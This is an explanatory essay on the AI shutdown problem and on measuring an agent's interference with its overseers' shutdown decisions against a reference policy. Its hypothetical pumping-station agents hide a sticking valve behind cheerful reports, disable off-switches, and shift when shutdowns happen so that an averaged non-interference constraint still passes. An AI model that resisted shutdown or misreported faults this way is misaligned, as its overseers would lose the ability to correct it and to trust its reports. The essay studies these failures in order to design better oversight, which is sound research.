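# Judging an AI system's interference with its own shutdown against a reference policy

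## Shutdown decisions and the need for a standard of comparison

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions toward a goal, such as repairing software or steering a vehicle, with little human involvement. The people responsible for an agent usually want to be able to turn it off. AI safety researchers use the term "shutdown problem" for the task of building an agent that does useful work without interfering with that ability.

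Most goals are easier for an AI system to reach while it is running than while it is switched off. A simple program can't act on that fact, but a capable agent might disable its off-switch, copy itself to another server, or talk its operators out of stopping it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) gave an early formulation of the problem and called a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite default incentives to resist. There is some evidence of the problem in current systems. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found that none of seven current models complied with shutdown requests in every scenario they tried.

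*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives a narrower statement that much later work starts from. The agent should (1) shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, (2) not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and (3) otherwise pursue its goals competently. An engineer can test the first condition by pressing the button, and the third by measuring how well the agent does its job. The second is harder to test because it concerns the agent's effect on someone else's decision. Any agent that people watch and hear from will affect what they decide to some extent, so to say that the agent interfered, one has to say what would have happened otherwise.

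A policy is a rule that specifies what a system does, or with what probability, in each situation. An overseer is a person or body entitled to decide whether the system is shut down. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) stresses that who holds this entitlement is as much a legal and institutional matter as a technical one. Anyone may press the red stop button beside an escalator, while a chemical plant leaves shutdown to trained operators. With AI agents, the entitlement can be openly disputed. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an AI company, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and it contested the order. A rule against influencing "the overseers" is therefore unclear until someone specifies who they are.

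### What "prevent" and "cause" take for granted

Thornley proves his first theorem in a deliberately simple setting where the agent has three options. If it leaves the button alone, someone presses it at the next step with probability *g*. Trying to prevent the pressing lowers the probability to *f*, and trying to cause it raises the probability to *h*, so 0 ≤ *f* < *g* < *h* ≤ 1. The choice affects only how likely the button is to be pressed.

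Roughly, the theorem is that an agent which prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably choose to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably choose to cause it. ("Prefers" here describes a pattern in the agent's choices, whether or not it has an inner life.) For example, suppose staying on is worth 10 to the agent and being off is worth 0, with *f* = 0.1, *g* = 0.3 and *h* = 0.6. Preventing the press then has an expected value of 9, compared with 7 for leaving the button alone and 4 for causing the press. Only an agent that values the two outcomes exactly equally, or has no preference between them, lacks an incentive to interfere.

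The proof relies on six conditions, most of them standard assumptions about consistent choice. One less standard condition is that the agent must be indifferent to whether it has tampered with the button, as long as everything else comes out the same. Developers could try to break this condition by training the agent to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts that this would give much assurance. If they penalise the agent for blocking a person's path to the button until it stops, it may have learned a general aversion to manipulating the button, or only an aversion to blocking paths. A powerful agent would have many other methods, such as hiding behaviour it expects people to dislike, using misleading arguments, promises or threats, making a decoy button, or getting another agent to do the blocking. Thornley sees no simple formula for deciding whether a given action counts as button manipulation,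 and the aversion might also be too weak to outweigh a large enough prize.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the theorem proves less than it seems to, because it describes what an agent does given its preferences before anyone has asked it to stop. A request gives the agent new information. If the agent cares at all about human preferences, or takes the request as a sign of danger, it may prefer to shut down once asked, much as a dog that would rather eat something foul will drop it on command. This is a fair objection to the claim that shutdown resistance is close to inevitable, but it doesn't clarify what "prevent" means.

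In the theorem, preventing a button press means lowering its probability below *g*, and causing one means raising it above *g*. Thornley can reasonably stipulate, for his purposes, which of the three options counts as leaving the button alone, but in a working deployment nobody labels the options.

Suppose an agent runs a pumping station where a valve has begun to stick, and it sends its overseers a weekly status note. The overseers will shut the agent down with probability 0.05 if the note is cheerful and omits the valve, 0.2 if the agent sends no note, because silence makes people uneasy, and 0.5 if the note gives a full account of the fault. Whether the agent has manipulated the shutdown button depends on which behavior is the default. The full, honest account counts as an attempt to cause shutdown if the default is silence, while silence counts as preventing shutdown if the default is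 the honest account. Thornley describes the neutral option as one where humans have total control over the button, but that doesn't identify the default, because in all three cases the button works and the overseers are free to press it.

The probabilities in Thornley's framework represent the agent's own beliefs. An agent with a poor model of its overseers could therefore expect an action to leave the pressing probability at *g* when the action actually shifts it considerably. An outside party that wants to hold an agent to the second condition needs a *g* that does not depend on what the agent reports.

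### Whether causing shutdown should count

Thorstad disputes the theorem and also rewrites the conditions. He replaces the button with a more general shutdown request, and he ties the conditions to specified circumstances because the desirable shutdown behaviour may depend on them. He also drops the ban on causing shutdown, because he does not assume that it is undesirable for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. His remaining conditions require agents to shut down when asked, not to try to prevent requests, and otherwise to pursue their goals competently.

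The pumping station example shows why Thorstad's version is appealing. An agent that reports a serious fault in itself makes people more likely to turn it off, but such reports are usually desirable. Under Thorstad's version, an honest report breaks no rule, whatever the default.

Soares and colleagues, however, worried that an agent that preferred to be off would have an incentive to manipulate people into switching it off, and might do real damage to alarm them. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) discuss this worry in *Shutdown-seeking AI* and judge it not so serious. They go much further than Thorstad and propose building agents that aim at their own shutdown, partly because such an agent, if it worked out how to escape human control, would turn itself off rather than harm anyone. Even so, needless stops can do harm. Perez notes that pressing an escalator's stop button without cause can injure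 riders.

The choice between the two versions depends on how bad false alarms would be in a given job, and it seems reasonable to expect different answers for a research assistant and a power grid. Both versions still need a default. Thornley's condition sets a lower and an upper limit at *g*, and Thorstad's keeps only the lower limit. In the pumping station, we can't use Thorstad's rule to tell whether the silent agent is preventing a request until someone has decided what the overseers were supposed to hear.

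### Putting the constraint ahead of the task

Once a default is in place, one has to decide how much the rule against interference should weigh when it conflicts with the agent's task. If the rule is one consideration among many, a large enough gain on the task will outweigh it. Many writers therefore want the rule to have lexical priority, which means that the task would matter only in choosing among actions that satisfy the rule equally well. The analogy is with the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

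Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, works this out for a simple game in which an assistant can act at once and disable the off-switch, wait for a human to approve, or turn itself off. The assistant has five separate values, in this order:

1. Deference: it scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting unilaterally or turning itself off.
2. Switch access: it loses points for any change in the predicted chance that the off-switch works.
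3. Truthfulness: +1 if every message it sends is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: it loses up to one point for actions that change how well a range of other goals could still be achieved.
5. Ordinary usefulness on the task, which must lie between −*B* and *B* for some fixed number *B*.

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of the five values, with weights α₁ to α₅ that decrease and leave large gaps. The main condition is α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + *B*α₅. Doubling both sides shows why it works. Failing to wait lowers the sum by 2α₁, since the deference score drops from +1 to −1. The most that the assistant could gain in exchange is 2α₃ on truthfulness, α₄ on impact and 2*B*α₅ on the task. If the loss always exceeds the possible gain, no task can make failing to wait worthwhile. With *B* = 10 and the impact penalty at its full size, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all of Nayebi's conditions.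 He proves that under these conditions every optimal policy waits, preserves the switch, tells the truth and only then attends to the task. A companion result shows that in the more realistic case where the system has learned the five values imperfectly, the probability of a failure grows at most in proportion to the error.

Perez reports a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary utility scale cannot express the rule "never disobey a shutdown command", because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any task reward. Nayebi can use finite weights because he bounds the reward by *B*.

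Nayebi has to add his own standard of comparison for the agent's conduct, because none of this provides one. In the multi-round version of his game, a meter between 0 and 1 tracks how much control the humans have lost. A move counts as interference if it disables, hides or presses the switch, or if it raises the meter's expected reading above what a "no-op", an action that does nothing, would have produced. His low-impact value uses a similar comparison, with an imaginary inaction that leaves the world exactly as it was.

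This choice of default matters more when the constraint has lexical priority over the task. The agent will then give up any amount of useful work to match the default, even a badly chosen one. If the constraint were instead weighed against the task, the agent would depart from a bad default once matching it meant losing enough useful work.

### Doing nothing as a default

Inaction is the natural first candidate for a standard of comparison because it needs no design work and looks harmless in many settings, but in others it is dangerous. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) explain this problem in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. An impact regularizer is a penalty that developers subtract from an agent's reward when its actions change its surroundings. The penalty depends on how far the actual state of the world is from a baseline, the state that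 some default policy would have produced. Standing still is a good default policy for a cleaning robot, but a car on a highway will probably crash if its controller does nothing.

Changing when the imagined inaction begins doesn't help much. Some methods use a baseline in which the agent has done nothing since its last step, which on a highway means letting go of the wheel at speed. Others use one in which it has done nothing from the start, which also fails if the agent took over from a human driver in a moving car.

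Lindner and colleagues were writing about damage to the surroundings rather than overseers' decisions, but their example also applies to shutdown. Suppose the car's overseers have a stop button. If the controller does nothing, the car drifts toward the barrier and they almost certainly press the button, so *g* is close to 1. If the controller drives well, they have no reason to press it. Measured against inaction, ordinary good driving therefore lowers the probability of shutdown from near 1 to near 0, and counts as a large act of prevention. If a constraint against such prevention had lexical priority, it would require the agent to drive worse.

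Stopping can also be dangerous. Perez gives the example of process plants, where an abrupt halt can cause the release of material it was meant to prevent, so operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. The European Union's AI Act accordingly calls for high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state". For a system that can be dangerous to stop abruptly, ceasing to act is a poor model of both normal operation and shutdown.

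Lindner and colleagues mention the alternative of using a default policy that experts know to be safe. They add that designing one can take a long time and is not always feasible, and consider safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control an open problem.

### Candidates for the reference

A reference policy generalises that suggestion. Somebody chooses a policy in advance, and *g* becomes the probability that the overseers would have shut the system down if it had followed that policy. The agent may not move the actual probability of shutdown away from *g* by more than a set tolerance. Several kinds of policy could serve as the reference.

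- A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, before anyone trains it to follow instructions or pursue rewards, and its appeal is that nobody has yet given it a task that shutdown would cut short.
- An earlier system is one that the overseers have already worked with and have come to trust on its record.
- A scripted controller is a program with fixed, written rules for what to do and what to report, which people can read before they rely on it.
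- A human demonstrator is a trusted person doing the same job, in practice often through an imitation policy, meaning a learned model of how that person would act.

At the pumping station, these could easily give four different values of *g*. A script that reports every valve reading would show the overseers the fault each week, while a human operator might mention it only after it got worse.

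## How interference is measured against a reference policy

Only one policy at a time can run the pumping station, so someone has to predict what the overseers would have decided under the other one. One way is to fix a situation, including what the overseers already know, and run the agent and the reference policy separately in the same model of the world. The model has to include the overseers because their decision is the outcome of interest.

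With the agent in control, the overseers order shutdown within some agreed period with probability *p*. With the reference in control, they do so with probability *r*, which takes the place of Thornley's *g*. The non-interference constraint is

|*p* − *r*| ≤ ε

where ε (epsilon) is a tolerance that someone sets in advance. A tolerance of zero would be unworkable, since two policies that send even slightly different reports will affect the overseers slightly differently.

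*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews research on AI systems that change the world as little as possible. According to the review, judging a system's impact requires a default world to compare against, a measure of impact and a model for predicting effects. The measure is hard to choose because every action moves an enormous number of atoms, and people care about very few of those changes. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system calculates that its actions will disturb the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. The shutdown constraint mostly avoids this problem because it measures a single yes-or-no decision.

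Prediction is harder here because the model has to predict people. Using the same model for both runs helps somewhat. If the simulated overseers are too nervous by about the same amount in each run, *p* and *r* are both too high, but the gap between them stays roughly right. Naiff and Goel also assume that the agent does not tamper with its own world model to cheat the measure. An outside party could avoid relying on that assumption by keeping the model out of the agent's control.

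### Limiting one direction or both

The constraint above is two-sided, like Thornley's condition. A one-sided form keeps only the lower limit, as Thorstad prefers:

*p* ≥ *r* − ε

Suppose *r* is 0.12 and ε is 0.02. The two-sided form allows *p* to be from 0.10 to 0.14, and the one-sided form allows any *p* of at least 0.10. If an honest report of a serious fault would raise *p* to 0.5, only the one-sided form permits the report, but it also permits false alarms.

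Whether a penalty counts gains in an agent's options as well as losses can determine whether the agent disables its off-switch. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) trained simple agents in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. The agents lost reward for changing what they could still achieve, compared with a world in which they had done nothing. In one gridworld, an agent could disable an off-switch that would otherwise have ended the episode before the agent reached its goal. With two of the measures the researchers tried, agents penalized only for losing options disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change in their options left it alone. The likely reason is that staying on adds options, so a penalty on losses never applies.

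The one-sided shutdown constraint limits a different quantity, so this result doesn't count against it. Disabling the switch lowers *p*, which the one-sided form forbids. But anyone who drops one side of a limit should check which direction is dangerous for that quantity. Krakovna and colleagues also note that penalising every difference can keep an agent from making desirable changes. The two-sided constraint has the same drawback when it suppresses an honest report.

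### Added and inherited influence

In a typical week at the pumping station, the overseers don't know in advance whether anything is wrong. If they receive no reports, they order shutdown with probability 0.20. That probability is 0.12 if a base model writes the reports, 0.16 if an earlier system does, 0.24 if a scripted controller does, and 0.13 if the agent does. The tolerance is 0.02.

| Reference | *r* | Added influence (*p* − *r*) | Inherited influence (*r* − 0.20) | Does the agent pass? |
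|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.12 | +0.01 | −0.08 | Yes |
| Earlier system | 0.16 | −0.03 | −0.04 | No |
| Scripted controller | 0.24 | −0.11 | +0.04 | No |

The agent behaves identically in all three rows. It passes against the base model and fails against the other two, and the results are the same under the one-sided form.

Compared with silence, the agent has lowered the probability of shutdown by 0.07. If the reference is the base model, this total splits as

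−0.07 = (+0.01) + (−0.08)

The +0.01 is the influence the agent adds to what the base model would have had. The −0.08 is inherited influence, the effect the base model's own reports would have had on the overseers. The constraint limits only the added influence, so an agent can make its overseers considerably less likely to stop it and still comply, if the reference would have done nearly the same. This gives a developer a reason to pick a lenient reference.

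The two parts can also cancel. Suppose a different agent leaves the overseers at 0.20, the same as if they had heard nothing. Its total effect is zero, but it has added 0.08 relative to the base model, so it violates the two-sided constraint, though it satisfies the one-sided constraint.

The 0.20 baseline is a choice, because silence also affects the overseers. One could just as well start from overseers who inspect the pumps themselves, and who might order shutdown with probability 0.30. The base model's inherited influence would then be −0.18 instead of −0.08, and the scripted controller's would change sign, from +0.04 to −0.06. The added influence would stay the same in every row, because it depends only on *p* and *r*. One can therefore apply the constraint without choosing a baseline, but the size and direction of a reference's influence depend on that choice.

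### Baseline policies in research on side effects

The general idea comes from research on side effects, the unwanted changes that an agent makes to its surroundings while doing a task. For example, an agent carrying a box across a room shouldn't break a vase on the way. The penalty in Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper usually takes inaction as its baseline, but they mention that inaction can also be defined as "following some baseline policy". They wanted alternatives because, in a car that would crash under inaction, the penalty would not deter the agent from spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway. A baseline of following the road would fix this, but they thought it hard to define such a baseline without reference to the particular task.

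The baseline policy has a larger role in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). The agent earns a bonus for leaving the world in a state where it could still carry out other tasks later. The bonus discourages the agent from breaking vases, but it also gives the agent an incentive to take sushi away from a person who is about to eat it, because later tasks that involve the sushi would become impossible.

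To remove that incentive, the researchers introduce a baseline policy π′ that represents a "default course of action". They work out what state the world would be in if π′ had been running from the start. They then imagine two agents attempting the same future task, one starting from the actual state and the other from the baseline state, and give the bonus only when both succeed. Since the person would have eaten the sushi under the baseline, the agent gains nothing by saving it.

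They formally define a bonus as creating an interference incentive if some policy would collect more of it than π′ when the reward for the agent's current task is set to zero. The agent then has a reason to depart from the default for a purpose other than its task. They prove that their modified bonus never creates this incentive in a deterministic world, where the same actions always have the same results. In a gridworld with a sushi conveyor belt, the agent took the sushi in every episode without the baseline and never with it. A version that estimated the bonus with a small neural network was less reliable, averaging 0.64 interferences per episode without the baseline and 0.05 with it.

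The shutdown constraint borrows the baseline policy from Krakovna and colleagues but defines interference differently. In their definition, an agent interferes only if it departs from that policy for some purpose other than its task. The shutdown constraint counts any change in the overseers' decision beyond ε, even if the change is a by-product of doing the task well. It is stricter in that respect, and easier for an outsider to check, because nobody has to establish why the agent did something.

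The baseline also has a different purpose. The 2020 paper describes it as what happens by default, whether or not that is safe or effective. Krakovna, posting as Vika, made the same point that year in the comments on her forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020). A reader asked whether the baseline should reflect what ought to happen, and she replied that its role is to filter out effects that the agent did not cause. If someone would have died even if nobody had deployed the agent, the death would not be part of the agent's impact.

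That reasoning works well for inaction, but I don't think it carries over to an active reference.

In a default world without the agent, outcomes happen without the agent's help, but when the default is a base model's reports, the agent itself sends the reassuring notes that account for the −0.08. The constraint allows these notes because the base model would have sent similar ones, so a developer who relies on the constraint needs the reference policy to be good, not just typical.

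In the same comments, Alex Turner, another researcher, suggested training a "dumber" policy and using it as the baseline, so that the comparison would reflect what should normally happen. This is closer to the shutdown proposal. The experiments in both of Krakovna's papers used doing nothing as the only baseline policy, so they don't show how well a baseline that takes actions would work.

### When the reference takes over

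Specifying a situation includes specifying when the reference policy would take over from the agent. In a stepwise comparison, the reference policy replaces only the agent's latest action, which can miss delayed effects. In the 2020 paper's example, an agent drops a vase from a tall building. By the time the vase lands, it would break no matter what the agent did next, so the broken vase has become the default.

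The same thing can happen with overseers. Suppose the agent sends a falsely reassuring report on Monday. If the reference takes over on Tuesday, it faces overseers who have already read that report, so *r* is low as well and the agent passes. One could extend each run into the future and penalize the agent on Monday for the report's effect on Tuesday. But if it sends the report anyway, the agent still has no incentive to correct it on Tuesday.

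Starting the reference at the beginning of the deployment avoids this, and Krakovna and colleagues recommend it for measuring side effects. Its drawback is what they call offsetting, where the agent undoes its own work to return the world to the baseline. In one of their gridworlds, an agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had not intervened.

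Offsetting can help oversight, as when an agent corrects Monday's false report, or harm it, as when an agent follows an honest warning with soothing notes until *p* falls back to *r*. Vika suggests relying on the task reward to discourage the harmful kind, but the task reward can't outweigh the constraint if the constraint has lexical priority. The one-sided form works better because it gives the agent a reason to correct a false reassurance, which had pushed *p* too low, but no reason to play down an honest warning.

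### Why one overall probability is too coarse

So far *p* and *r* have each been a single number for a whole week or deployment, and a single number can hide a great deal. Suppose faults occur at the station on 10% of days. With the reference in control, the overseers order shutdown on 90% of fault days and 5% of other days. With the agent in control, they order it on no fault days and on 15% of the others. The overall probabilities are

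- reference: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.135
- agent: 0.10 × 0 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135

The gap is zero, so the agent passes at any tolerance. But over 1,000 days, the agent prevents all 90 shutdowns that would have happened on days with a fault under the reference policy. It keeps the total the same by causing 90 extra shutdowns on days without a fault.

The overall constraint fixes the number of shutdowns but lets the agent choose when they happen. If faults tend to occur on days of heavy demand, the agent can pump more water by hiding those faults and raising false alarms when demand is low.

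Comparing the policies case by case fixes this. For each kind of situation *c*, the constraint becomes |*p*<sub>c</sub> − *r*<sub>c</sub>| ≤ ε, or *p*<sub>c</sub> ≥ *r*<sub>c</sub> − ε in the one-sided form. The agent fails both forms on fault days, when its probability is 0.90 below the reference. On other days its probability is 0.10 above the reference, so it fails only the two-sided form.

This takes much more work to check. Someone has to decide which situations to separate, and an agent can still shift shutdowns around within any group that is too broad. Someone also has to identify the fault days without relying on the agent's reports, since an agent that hides faults would cause some of those days to be misclassified.

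Rare cases also produce little data. The station has about 36 fault days a year. If the overseers order shutdown on 90% of them, a year of records is enough to estimate that rate only to within about 10 percentage points. Estimating it to within 2 points, to match a tolerance of 0.02, would take about 900 fault days, or about 25 years. A simulator can produce 900 fault days in an afternoon, but the accuracy of the estimate then depends on how closely the simulated overseers match the real ones.

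One way to reduce the burden is to check only the cases that matter most. Thorstad similarly limits his conditions to circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. An operator could enforce the constraint strictly on fault days and loosely on other days, but this makes it even more important to know which days are fault days.

### Averages and single occasions

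Sorting by case still leaves an average within each case. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) studies this problem for changes to websites and social programmes. If half of users click on a page before a redesign and half click after it, the redesign may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped everyone who would have clicked and led everyone else to start. The data can't show which happened, because we never see how the same user would have responded to the other version. But we can calculate the smallest and largest shares of people whom the change could have made worse off.

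Kallus doesn't discuss shutdown, but his formulas apply directly. Call a shutdown "lost" if the overseers would have ordered it under the reference and don't order it under the agent. The share of occasions with a lost shutdown must lie between max(*r* − *p*, 0) and min(*r*, 1 − *p*). With only the overall figure of 13.5% for both policies, that share could be anywhere from 0 to 13.5% of days. Separating the cases narrows the range:

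- On fault days, the share is exactly 90%, because the agent's overseers never order shutdown.
- On other days, it lies between 0 and 5%.
- Weighted by how often each kind of day occurs, the total lies between 9% and 13.5% of all days.

The breakdown therefore proves that the agent has removed a substantial number of shutdowns, which the overall figure could not do. But Kallus also proves that the data can determine the share of lost shutdowns exactly only where the outcome under one of the two options is certain, as on the fault days here. If *p* and *r* were both 0.5 within some case, the agent would pass perfectly, and the share could still be anything from 0 to 50%. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, similarly point out that comparing subgroups of patients only compares averages within smaller groups, and that even a randomised trial doesn't show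 what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment.

Krakovna and colleagues describe this difficulty in an appendix to the 2020 paper. They imagine an agent whose default is to stand still in a room. A person walks in and, 10% of the time, knocks over a vase. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase itself in the other 90%. An average over both possibilities can't represent this, so they propose comparing the agent with a specific counterfactual, which is what would have happened on that occasion. In a simulator, this can be done by giving the agent's run and the default run the same random seed, the starting number that determines every chance event. They say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

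Even in a simulator, a shared seed determines what would have happened under the other policy only because a programmer has decided how chance affects the overseers. Suppose the program draws a number between 0 and 1 each time, and the overseers order shutdown under either policy if the number is below 0.5. With shared seeds, the two runs always agree. If the programmer instead has the overseers order shutdown under the agent when the number is above 0.5, and leaves the rule for the reference policy unchanged, both probabilities are still 0.5 but the runs always disagree. No one could tell from records of real shutdowns which program is right. Outside a simulator, then, a careful case-by-case comparison is probably the best anyone can do.

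Influences can also cancel on a single occasion. An agent might lower the chance of shutdown by leaving a fault out of its report, then raise it again by running the pumps so hard that an alarm goes off. Yan and colleagues construct a medical example in which a drug harms half of the patients directly but helps them equally through its effect on something else, while the other half are helped directly and harmed indirectly. No patient is worse off overall, yet every patient is harmed along one of the two paths. Similarly, *p* could equal *r* on every occasion even though the agent misleads its overseers each time. If the objection is to the misleading report itself, limiting the final probability isn't enough, and the method must treat the paths separately, as some training methods do.

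## Training the agent as if the reference had shaped the overseers

A recommendation system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by shifting its users' tastes toward ones that are easier to predict. A better reward function is hard to write, because somebody would have to decide which tastes people ought to have. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) avoids this question by changing what the agent gets credit for. Its path-specific objective credits an action only with effects that occur through permitted causal paths. The system would get credit for clicks that come from choosing an article well, but not for those that come from changing the reader.

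The paper by Farquhar and colleagues deals with users and bystanders, not shutdown. The pumping station examples below extend the method to overseers.

### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues divide the world into robust state, *S*, which designers know how to reward, and delicate state, *Z*, which the agent should not use as a means to its goal. Delicate state is hard to specify a reward for, and deliberate action can easily harm it. The reward may be hard to specify because people have no defensible ranking of a variable's possible values, as with political opinions, or because the designers don't trust themselves to write one down. It may also be hard because the agent can disable whatever enforces the reward, or because the law forbids aiming at the variable, as with a share price. Or the variable may be someone else's responsibility, as when a judge applies the law without regard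 to the political consequences.

An overseer's beliefs and shutdown decision fit this description well. The developers of the pumping station's agent have overseers because they don't know exactly when the station should stop. If they knew, they could reward the agent for stopping then.

Removing the agent's motive to change *Z* protects *Z* only if *Z* is stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at changing it is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives clumsy handling.

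### Finding the incentive in a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem in which arrows show what affects what. Some nodes represent the agent's decisions, some represent the rewards it tries to maximise, and the rest represent everything else that matters. At the pumping station, one arrow would run from the agent's report to the overseers' decision, and another from their decision to the amount of water pumped, which earns the reward. Another path would run from the agent's control of the pumps to the amount of water pumped without passing through the overseers.

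An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it could change its expected reward by setting that variable independently of its action's other effects. In the diagram, this incentive can exist only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. Here such a chain runs through the overseers, so the agent may gain by influencing them. Deleting the arrows from the agent's actions to the overseers breaks the chain and removes the incentive.

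The developers can delete those arrows in the model they use to score the agent during training, though nobody can delete them at a real station, because the overseers will read the reports.

### Scoring the action with a borrowed value

The scoring works as follows. The developers forecast what *Z* would have been if a default policy had been in control. They put that forecast into the model in place of whatever the agent's own action would have caused, and then calculate how much reward the action would bring. The score of an action *a* is

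*U*(*a*, *Z*<sub>ref</sub>)

where *U* is the total reward and *Z*<sub>ref</sub> is the delicate state under the default. The formal definition also subtracts the reward that the default action would have earned with the same *Z*<sub>ref</sub>. That amount is the same whichever action the agent picks, so it doesn't affect the choice.

Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to choose the borrowed value. The table compares them with ordinary training, and the last column shows how they apply to shutdown.

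| Method | Value of *Z* in the score | When it is suitable | At the pumping station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What *Z* would become under a trustworthy default policy | The designers can simulate the whole system | The overseers' decision after a scripted controller's reports |
| State baseline | What *Z* would become under a simple rule for how it usually changes | The designers know how *Z* tends to develop | A rule that trust grows slightly after each quiet week |
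| Fixed state | The value that *Z* has now | *Z* is unlikely to change much | The overseers' present views and decision |
| Ordinary training | What *Z* becomes under the agent | It leaves the incentive in place | The overseers' decision after the agent's own reports |

Only the policy baseline uses a reference policy in the full sense, and Farquhar and colleagues consider it the most principled of the three.

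All three require that the borrowed value not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. Suppose the developers interview the overseers on Friday to estimate how they would have reacted to the scripted controller. If the overseers have been reading the agent's notes since Monday, those notes will affect their answers. The agent can then raise its score by influencing the interviews, so it again has an incentive to influence the overseers.

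The borrowed value should also not depend on the policy in training, because the standard proofs that training converges assume that it doesn't. (Decoupled approval, a related method, uses the agent's own policy as the reference.)

### What changes at the pumping station

In the week when the valve begins to stick, the probability of shutdown is 0.05 after a cheerful note, 0.2 after silence and 0.5 after a full account. If a week of pumping is worth 10 to the agent and a week switched off is worth 0, then in ordinary training the cheerful note scores 9.5, silence 8 and the full account 5, so the agent learns to write the cheerful note.

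Suppose a scripted controller, which lists every valve reading, would have led the overseers to order shutdown with probability 0.4. If the score uses this probability, all three reports are worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the agent gains nothing by reassuring the overseers. The 0.4 includes the script's effect on the overseers (its inherited influence), which the training takes as given.

Training also gives the agent no incentive to be honest, since all three reports score the same. If writing the full account requires a brief inspection that cuts the week's pumping from 10 to 9.9, that account's score falls to 5.94, and the agent learns to write one of the other two reports. To get honest reports, the developers would have to reward accuracy separately, by checking the reports against the valve rather than against the overseers' reaction.

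In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) found both the benefit and this drawback in two small games. In one game, a player who is strong 90% of the time chooses to defend or retreat while an opponent watches. The opponent wants to attack only a weak player. The player does best by always defending, which deceives the opponent whenever the player is weak. When the researchers cut the path from the player's move to the opponent's decision during training, the player learned the honest policy of retreating when weak.

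In the other game, the player sees a hidden number and scores only through the opponent's guess about it. Cutting the path left the player with no way to affect its own reward, so it learned nothing. A path-specific objective blocks teaching and honest persuasion along with deception. Sahbane and colleagues got better results in this game with shielding, which starts with a known safe reference policy and moves to a better-scoring policy only after checking that the new policy doesn't deceive. With shielding, the player learned to report the number truthfully. The check covers every possible situation, which is feasible in games this small but might not be in realistic settings.

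Cutting the path through the overseers also means that the prospect of shutdown no longer deters the agent, which a developer might not expect. Suppose the agent could run the pumps at a higher speed, which would raise the value of a week's pumping from 10 to 12 but set off alarms, so that the overseers would order shutdown with probability 0.7. In ordinary training this scores 0.3 × 12 = 3.6, and the agent avoids it. With the borrowed value it scores 0.6 × 12 = 7.2, more than the 6 for normal speed, so the agent runs the pumps too fast. The overseers can still stop the station, but anything they want to deter needs its own penalty in the task reward.

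### The two experiments

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method in a simple simulated world where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is so slow that the agent earns a reward of only 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

An ordinary agent pushed the person aside and scored 10. The researchers trained a second agent with the fixed-state option, which always calculated its score as if the person were still on the path. Pushing then gained it nothing, so it took the long path and scored 1. The ordinary agent scored −1 under a corrected reward that subtracted 11 points for pushing, while the second agent still scored 1. The method is meant for cases where nobody can say what the penalty should be. In a case this simple, a designer could just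 add the penalty.

When the researchers made the constrained agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. It then took the short path, because the river was now the person's current position. Its average reward rose to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues consider this behavior usually desirable, since the agent adapts to changes it did not seek. It is less desirable with overseers because, as in the stepwise comparison, the agent would have no reason to correct a falsely reassuring report they had already read.

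The second experiment used an existing simulation of content recommendation with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A recommender earns a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users grow more interested in whatever the recommender shows them. Every 10 steps, copies of the best-scoring recommenders replace the worst, which favors those that have made their users more predictable. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, reasoning that a service may fairly earn loyalty but shouldn't reshape people's tastes to get it.

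They then changed how the recommenders were compared and tried all three options for the borrowed value. For the policy baseline, they used a recommender that picks articles uniformly at random. Over 2,000 steps and 100 random seeds, all three options slowed the drift in preferences, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

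Users' preferences still drifted. Even a random recommender caused some drift, because users in this simulation always grow fonder of what they see. An accurate recommender causes more, since it keeps showing people the topics they already like. The method removes the incentive to change users' preferences, but it can't remove changes that result from making recommendations at all.

The same could easily happen with overseers. An agent that keeps the pumps running for a year will probably make its overseers more relaxed, even if its training never rewarded it for this. They may then miss a fault that they would have caught in the first month. Whether their judgement is stable enough to withstand this depends on the particular people and procedures. Farquhar and colleagues note that stability is hard to prove, though one bad example can disprove it. They suggest that systems which already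 withstand competing pressures, such as people's political preferences, may be reasonable candidates for stability. Overseers who get most of their information from a single agent are not in that position.

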